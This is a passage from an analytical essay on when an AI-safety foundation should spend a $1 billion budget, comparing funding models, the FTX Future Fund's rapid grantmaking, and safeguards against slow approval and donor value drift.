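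The result is also less strange than it sounds, because the most likely arrival year can be long before the median. Cook and Corlouer used a log-normal curve for arrival dates, which rises quickly and has a long tail. If the median is 2040 and the chance of arrival by 2060 is 75%, the most likely single year is around 2027. A funder could start its heaviest spending several years after that and still start well before the median.

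A weakness of the log-normal curve is that it gives almost no probability to the first year or two, so waiting at the start carries little risk in the model. Cook and Corlouer agree that giving the next few years more probability would raise early spending.

### Dickens's earlier model and its 5% ceiling

In 2021, Michael Dickens had calculated much lower spending rates. In his model, all AI safety donors decide together, once per decade for two centuries, how much to spend on research. They don't know in advance when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. Everyone dies if the donors haven't paid for enough research when AGI arrives. Otherwise, they can spend their remaining money on other good things.

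| Median time until AGI | Recommended spending |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years | Up to 3% a year |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Dickens agreed with Cook and Corlouer that funders should spend faster if AGI is near. But his highest rate was 5% a year, even with a median AGI date only a decade away, while Cook and Corlouer's rates were 25–35% for a median of 2030.

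Most of the gap probably comes from the value assigned to leftover money. Dickens set the value of a good outcome equal to the logarithm of the donors' remaining capital. That value is 6.9 if they have $1,000 million left and 6.2 if they have $500 million left. Spending half of the $1,000 million is therefore worthwhile only if it raises a 50% chance of survival above about 56%. Cook and Corlouer give leftover money no value, so their funder doesn't face this trade-off.

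An earlier version of Dickens's own model supports this explanation. Its only goal was to minimise the chance of extinction, and the resulting schedule had donors spend a much larger share of their capital each decade, in some cases all of it. He changed the model because the conclusion seemed trivial if donors had nothing else to spend money on. A reader objected that leftover capital hardly matters next to the survival of humanity. Dickens replied that he had no firm view of the world after AGI, and that he preferred the new version because it gave a stronger result, even if it wasn't more accurate.

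The logarithm also brings back Trammell's problem with units. If the donors count in billions, the logarithm of $1 billion is zero, which is also the model's value for extinction.

The models also treat late spending differently. Dickens assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research at once, so they lose little by waiting unless AGI arrives before they spend it. In Cook and Corlouer's model, rushed spending is very inefficient and influence gets more expensive every year. Both assumptions favour starting earlier.

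The foundation aims only to lower the risk from superhuman AI, so it should follow the version without leftover money, and the 5% ceiling doesn't apply to it. Cook also thinks money will most likely be useless after AGI and takes this as a reason to donate more aggressively. A donor who hopes to do good with money after AGI has more reason to use Dickens's later version.

### Which 2022 inputs are out of date

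Several of Cook and Corlouer's inputs now look wrong, including their dates for AGI. Their most urgent case assumed a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In Cook and Corlouer's model, funders should spend faster if they expect AGI sooner.

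The starting budget has changed just as much. Cook and Corlouer assumed $4 billion for AI risk, based on total wealth of about $32 billion among effective altruist donors. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after they published. Donors have since become far richer. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) starts from an estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets for all causes and asks how much could reach AI safety. In the model, a much larger budget also leads to faster spending.

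| Input | Value in 2022 | Change since then | Effect on early spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | Even odds by 2030 in the most urgent case | Many forecasts are earlier | Raises it |
| Money for AI safety | $4 billion | Probably at least ten times as much | Raises it |
| Cost of influence | 1.7 times the 2015 cost | More donors and more opponents | Raises it if costs are still climbing |
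| Growth of unspent money | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% | Some donors expect far more | Unclear |
| Work after a warning | Extra money achieves little | AI labour is useful for some research | Probably lowers it |
| Research by others | Left out | AI companies are automating safety research | Unclear |

Faster growth of a funder's money may either lower or raise the share it should spend now. In the two-period formula, raising growth from 1.5 times to the tenfold return that MacAskill and Davidson suggested on Forethought's podcast cuts that share from 58% to 17%. But when Cook and Corlouer tried slower growth, the best yearly spending rate fell, which suggests that faster growth would raise it. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes the funder richer, and a fund that grows by 20% a year can spend 20% without shrinking. In their model, the effect of being richer was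 stronger for growth rates between 5% and 20%. A tenfold return in three years is far outside that range, so their result is weak evidence about that case.

AI labour is the most important reason to doubt the old settings. With an exponent of 0.3, doing ten years' research in one year takes about 2,150 times the yearly spending. That may be roughly right for hiring people in a hurry, but not for renting computers. Returns in the model are even lower after a warning, when doubling the money buys only about 3.5% more research. Cook and Corlouer expected panic and thought only a few researchers inside secure laboratories could do useful work. They suggested that anyone who expects very capable AI tools before AGI should raise the returns for this period. The foundation should raise them if companies sell access to their best models. Otherwise, the original low returns may be right.

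Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was its handling of research by others, especially for people who expect AGI to take a long time. If other people do most of the necessary research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The funder can pay for work that companies neglect, but the model doesn't distinguish between kinds of research.

### A rough schedule for the foundation

The two-period formula extends easily to a whole schedule. The share of the starting budget to set aside for each year is proportional to:

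(chance that the year comes before the deadline × effectiveness)² × growth of the money by then

Take the three equally likely deadlines used earlier with Dickens's 2026 rule, at the end of 2027, 2029 and 2034, and suppose that investments grow by 10% a year. The remaining question is how effective the work will be each year. AI labour could make it more effective, while other donors' money could use up the best opportunities. Here are three possibilities:

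| Effectiveness of work | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 to 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% a year | 61% | 19% | 13% | 7% |
| Stays the same | 34% | 17% | 18% | 31% |
| Rises by 20% a year | 10% | 7% | 12% | 71% |

In the first year, the foundation would spend $609 million, $341 million or $104 million, depending on the trend. None of these trends is extreme. New giving by other donors could halve the effectiveness of spending within months, and AI could easily get more than 20% better at safety research each year.

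The foundation can't be sure which trend is right, but it can compare how much output it would lose by being wrong. If it follows the top row and effectiveness rises, or the bottom row and effectiveness falls, it gets about 32% less than the best possible output. If it follows the middle row, it loses only about 7% when effectiveness falls and 10% when it rises. Under these assumptions, spending about a third of the budget in 2027 is therefore fairly safe, even if the foundation has no idea whether late work will be more or less effective.

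## Setting the budget and keeping held-back money usable

The foundation can spend part of its $1 billion on work with long lead times, such as stockpiles and trusted organisations. It can spend another part now on preparation that makes later spending more effective, such as training people to check research done by AI. It can keep the rest in reserve for crunch time. Even Mowshowitz, who wants donors to spend down quickly, accepts in the passage quoted under Manifund's post that they can hedge across different futures.

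### Two budgets for $1 billion

The rule for dividing a budget between years also works for dividing it between uses. The share for each use is proportional to:

(chance that the spending helps in time × effectiveness)² × growth of the money before the foundation spends it

Suppose one funder expects superhuman AI at the end of 2028 and another expects it at the end of 2036, with crunch time taking up the last year in both cases. If investments grow by 10% a year, a reserve will be 1.1 times as large when the first funder's crunch time starts and 2.36 times as large when the second's does. Suppose also that a dollar is equally effective in all three uses if it helps in time, perhaps because better AI labour and competition from other donors cancel out. The chances in this table are guesses:

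| Use | Two-year funder: chance of helping | Two-year funder: budget | Ten-year funder: chance of helping | Ten-year funder: budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lead work | 50% | $156m | 90% | $377m |
| Preparation | 90% | $507m | 70% | $228m |
| Reserve | 70% | $337m | 60% | $395m |

Preparation is less likely to help the ten-year funder because trained people change jobs and tests go out of date. The reserves are similar in size, so under these guesses the expected date mostly affects how funders divide money between long-lead work and preparation.

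The two-year funder would spend $663 million in 2027. If the ten-year funder spread its long-lead money over three years and its preparation over nine, it would spend about $151 million in 2027 and $453 million by the end of 2029. The $453 million is within Manifund's 30–50% and far above MacAskill's 5%.

The next table changes one input at a time. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Change | Two-year: long-lead | Two-year: preparation | Two-year: reserve | Ten-year: long-lead | Ten-year: preparation | Ten-year: reserve |
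|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 156 | 507 | 337 | 377 | 228 | 395 |
| Long-lead work half as likely to finish in time | 44 | 574 | 382 | 131 | 318 | 551 |
| Late spending twice as effective | 78 | 252 | 670 | 173 | 104 | 723 |
| Reserve half as likely to be usable | 209 | 678 | 113 | 536 | 324 | 140 |

A funder who expects excellent AI labour might want to save two-thirds of its budget or more. But if it is also half as likely to spend the saved money in time, the two changes cancel out and it should save no more than before.

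The formula treats the three uses as separate, although preparation is meant to make the reserve more effective. If preparation and the reserve multiply each other's results, the two-year funder should split their combined $844 million evenly between them.

### Hesitation and slow approval

Wiblin told Cotra that if he ran Open Philanthropy, he could imagine dithering for a long time before committing billions of dollars, because he would worry that the signs of an intelligence explosion were a false alarm and that he would waste $10 billion. A foundation that will hesitate in crunch time probably hesitates already. For example, it may keep asking for more evidence after its own conditions have been met, or put off small purchases of AI labour that its staff agree are worthwhile.

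Even a willing foundation may approve grants slowly. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that at Open Philanthropy a fairly junior employee usually finds a possible grant and persuades a manager, who persuades someone more senior. A proposal may go through two or three layers of approval, sometimes four. Four layers taking two weeks each would use up almost a third of a six-month crunch time. Cotra thought a billion-dollar grant would need a different process, but she didn't know what it would look like.

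She was less worried about a future in which AI had already automated much of Open Philanthropy. Staff would then know from experience how useful AI was, and a team of 45 might be doing the work of 1,000. A harder case would be AI that was excellent at mathematics or safety research but still made terrible mistakes in grantmaking. The funder would have to spend heavily on AI labour that its own staff had little reason to trust. The funder can look for this problem now by timing its grants, especially the largest ones, from application to payment.

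People can work much faster in an emergency. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, hundreds of people lost grants its charitable foundation had promised them or feared they would have to return money they had already received. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for replacement funding. Cotra, who had worked there for more than six years without making a grant, made about 50 in about six weeks.

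That is encouraging, but spending a large reserve would be harder. Another funder had already chosen many of these people and projects, and some of the sums were small. Open Philanthropy made one emergency grant of $350,000 over three years to the University of Maryland for research on how neural networks generalise. Fifty grants of that size would total $17.5 million, so the two-year funder would need about 19 people working at Cotra's pace to spend its reserve in six weeks. Cotra also had no time to look deeply into any of the projects, and she came away wanting a much clearer account of how each line of research would reduce the risk.

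### What the FTX Future Fund got for its speed

The fund that had promised much of this money was itself an experiment in fast giving. According to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, it launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, by the end of the year. MacAskill was one of the five people who ran it. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million in about four months. That is about $33 million a month, while the two-year funder would have to spend $55 million a month throughout 2027.

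The Future Fund used three methods:

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff chose the projects | 25 | $73m | $2.9m |
| Outsiders spent budgets the fund gave them ("regranting") | 168 | $31m | $185,000 |
| Anyone could apply (an "open call") | 69 | $26m | $377,000 |

More than half of the money went to just 25 projects that the staff chose themselves. The staff thought other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway. Large grants to familiar organisations are therefore a quick way to spend a reserve, but they may add little.

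Through regranting, the fund found more projects that its staff wouldn't have known about. It gave over 100 regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It approved one grant within 24 hours, which let a law student take up biosecurity work instead of a job at a law firm. But by June, more than half of the regrantors hadn't made a grant, and the whole group had spent less than a third of the money set aside for it.

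The open call ran for three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. It took about twice as much work as the staff had hoped, much of it on borderline cases. Some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund had wanted projects that could start small and grow once they showed results, but it got few. The call also attracted few founders from outside the effective altruism community. One reader pointed out that three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job to develop a good proposal.

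A foundation that suddenly offers large sums in crunch time should expect the same problems. Early signs include vaguer applications, unrelated work described as AI safety, and lavish spending by grantees. Beckstead accepted in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (May 2022) that people had good reason to worry about fast spending with too little oversight. He thought some of the fund's grantees might be spending more than they should.

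All of this shows how fast the fund could give but little about what the grants achieved, because its staff were judging projects that had barely begun. They planned a more systematic review of regranting in October, and FTX collapsed a month later.

### Grants promised from volatile wealth

The FTX Future Fund's team resigned in November 2022, saying it looked as if the fund would be unable to honour many of its grant commitments (Fortune, 2022). FTX's bankruptcy estate recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, according to Open Philanthropy's summary of an examiner's report. Effective Ventures, the charity group that then included 80,000 Hours, repaid $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022.

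FTX's founder was later convicted of fraud, so this isn't what normally happens when a donor's investments fall. But even without fraud, a foundation that promises grants before selling the shares meant to fund them may be unable to pay if their price falls.

Open Philanthropy had a milder version of the problem. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, it changed its plans in mid-2022 because a fall in share prices had reduced its assets. Its grants still rose that year, from about $400 million to over $650 million. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy had no money invested there, but it suddenly had many more projects to consider. Shares in Meta, which its main donors depended on, had also fallen. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, pandemics and building the effective altruism community.

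*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how the funder ended its pause around the turn of the year. Staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX's funds, sometimes ranking the first $1 million of a grant separately from the next. They then worked out how far down the list they could afford to fund, and decided that only about 55% of their own past spending would meet the new standard.

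A six-week pause would use up almost a quarter of a six-month crunch time. A foundation can avoid most of that delay by keeping such a ranking up to date, so that it already knows what to cut if its investments halve and what to add if they double. It should also sell a small part of its reserve every year and send the cash to a grantee. If a lock-up, a tax problem or a missing signature makes that take months, the foundation still has time to fix the cause.

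### Value drift

Held-back money is no use if the people who control it no longer want to spend it on AI safety. In *William_MacAskill's Quick takes*, MacAskill says that very rich people who seem excited about giving almost always give nothing or a tiny fraction of their wealth, choose less important causes without much thought, or insist on following their own hunches. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, he and his colleagues spent a whole day hosting a very wealthy person, who eventually gave £5,000. A week later, a one-hour call with a social worker led to a larger donation.

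These are one person's experiences, but people newly rich from AI may delay in similar ways. According to Fortune (2026), most newly rich donors will probably put shares in a donor-advised fund before their company goes public, take the tax deduction and choose recipients later. Some feel overwhelmed by the choice and go back to work without deciding.

If there is a 5% chance each year that a donor's aims change for the worse, the two-year funder has a 95% chance of keeping its original purpose until crunch time, while the ten-year funder has only a 63% chance. This risk alone would account for almost all of the 40% risk that the ten-year funder allowed for its reserve, so that funder would have to save less or find a way to bind itself to its original purpose.

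Drift can be hard to tell apart from learning, since a donor who changes plans may have found something better. A change of plans is more worrying when nobody can point to new evidence for it, or when the deadline for deciding keeps moving back. A foundation can make drift easier to spot by writing down its reasons for saving and asking an outsider to check each year whether its behaviour matches them.

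### Safeguards and their costs

**Written triggers** tell the foundation to release money when it sees particular evidence. Here are some it might use:

| Evidence | What to release | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator finds a leading company improving its AI three times as fast as before | A quarter of the reserve | The answer depends on the method |
| AI both writes and reviews most code changes at a leading company | Another quarter | The company may keep this secret |
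| AI matches the foundation's grantees in a blind comparison of their work | Money for AI labour in that field | AI may be good at only a few fields |
| A leading company stops selling its best model | Money for the best models still on sale | The restriction may be temporary |

The foundation has to name the evaluator, the method and the exact threshold in advance. If its trigger had been progress at twice the earlier pace, METR's main estimate for Anthropic would have been close enough to that threshold for people to dispute whether it had been met. Some of METR's other analyses would have supported each side.

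Triggers can also go off too early or too late. Releasing a quarter of the reserve at a time limits what the two-year funder would spend on a false alarm to about $84 million. In case companies hide their progress, the funder could also set a date, such as June 2028, after which it spends the reserve regardless of the evidence. But it would then spend everything too soon if superhuman AI turned out to be further away.

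**Letting one named person decide** removes most layers of approval. The foundation could let that person approve grants of up to $50 million, with a deputy to cover absences. Two colleagues could have 72 hours to object, but only because of legal problems, conflicts of interest or likely harm, much as the Future Fund screened its regrants. However, one person's bad judgement could then waste a lot of money, and people will try to win that person's favour. One of the Future Fund's readers knew a former grantmaker who had quit partly because of the flattery.

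**Rehearsing large grants** would test whether the system works. Once a year, the foundation could try to choose, approve and pay a $25 million grant within two weeks, with much of the money going to AI labour. If haste makes the grant 30% less useful, the rehearsal in effect costs $7.5 million. Even a five-percentage-point increase in the chance that a $337 million reserve is usable is worth about $17 million, so one rehearsal a year could easily pay for itself, though ten might not.

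**A minimum yearly spend** keeps the staff in practice and makes endless postponement harder. Karnofsky calculated that, if investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, a funder that spends about 8% of its starting capital every year will run out in 20 years. One that spends 5.5% will run out in 50 years. Either rate would leave the ten-year funder with most of its money when crunch time starts, so it would need triggers as well as a minimum. A minimum also forces the foundation to make some weak grants in years with few good projects.

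**Handing the money over irrevocably** is the strongest protection against a donor changing their mind. On Forethought's podcast, MacAskill and Davidson discussed giving control to independent foundations bound by a written constitution. The donor can't take the money back, but also can't correct a badly written constitution, and the new trustees may also drift from the original purpose.

Suppose independence cuts the yearly chance of drift from 5% to 2%, but there is a 10% chance that the constitution turns out to be seriously wrong. The ten-year funder's chance of keeping a useful purpose rises from 63% to 75%. The two-year funder's chance falls from 95% to 88%, because it has too little time to drift for independence to make up for the risk of a bad constitution. The ten-year funder should therefore consider a handover, and the two-year funder should probably rely on triggers.

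### Small donors, governments and AI companies

Someone with $20,000 a year to give doesn't need most of this. They have less reason to wait than a large donor, and they can approve a grant in an afternoon. The Future Fund made 119 grants of less than $50,000, totaling only about $2 million. Small donors could pay for many such grants, particularly if they know the people involved. If they also care about other causes, they could agree to fund AI safety now in exchange for another donor funding it later.

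A government agency on a yearly budget often can't save, because it loses whatever it hasn't spent by the end of the year. It should spend its money on preparation and work that takes a long time, and ask lawmakers for emergency powers to use in crunch time. These could include a contingency fund that opens when conditions set in writing are met, and contracts it can activate at short notice for computing power. Lawmakers may be reluctant to grant money and powers for an event that might never come.

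Governments also have powers that donors can't buy. Wiblin once worked at Australia's Productivity Commission, which could demand almost any document from any company in the country, although he never saw it do so. An agency with that power could check whether a trigger that depends on companies' secrets had been met. It would still need staff who could use AI, and Cotra worries that red tape will leave regulators far behind the companies they regulate in using it.

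An AI company with its own computing power doesn't need anyone to sell it any, but it can't save unused chip hours for later. Its schedule should therefore set the share of current computing power that goes to safety each year. Moving from 3% to 48% in one step would disrupt most of the company. Doubling the share every six months would take two years and give the company time to learn how to use the extra power. Its products would progress more slowly while competitors get ahead, and OpenAI's broken promise of 20% for safety shows how easily managers can give in to that pressure.

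### Questions to ask about someone else's schedule

1. When does it assume the point of no return will come, and how much would the first year's spending change if that date moved by two years?
2. How much better does late work have to be than early work for the reserve to make sense?
3. Does it allow for the growth of other donors' giving, or only for the growth of its own investments?
4. Will the long-lead projects be finished in time?
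5. What evidence would release the reserve, who measures it, and has it already appeared?
6. Who could approve $100 million this week, and what is the largest grant that person has ever made in a hurry?
7. If its investments halved tomorrow, could the funder still keep every promise it has made?
8. Does the person recommending the schedule gain if donors follow it?
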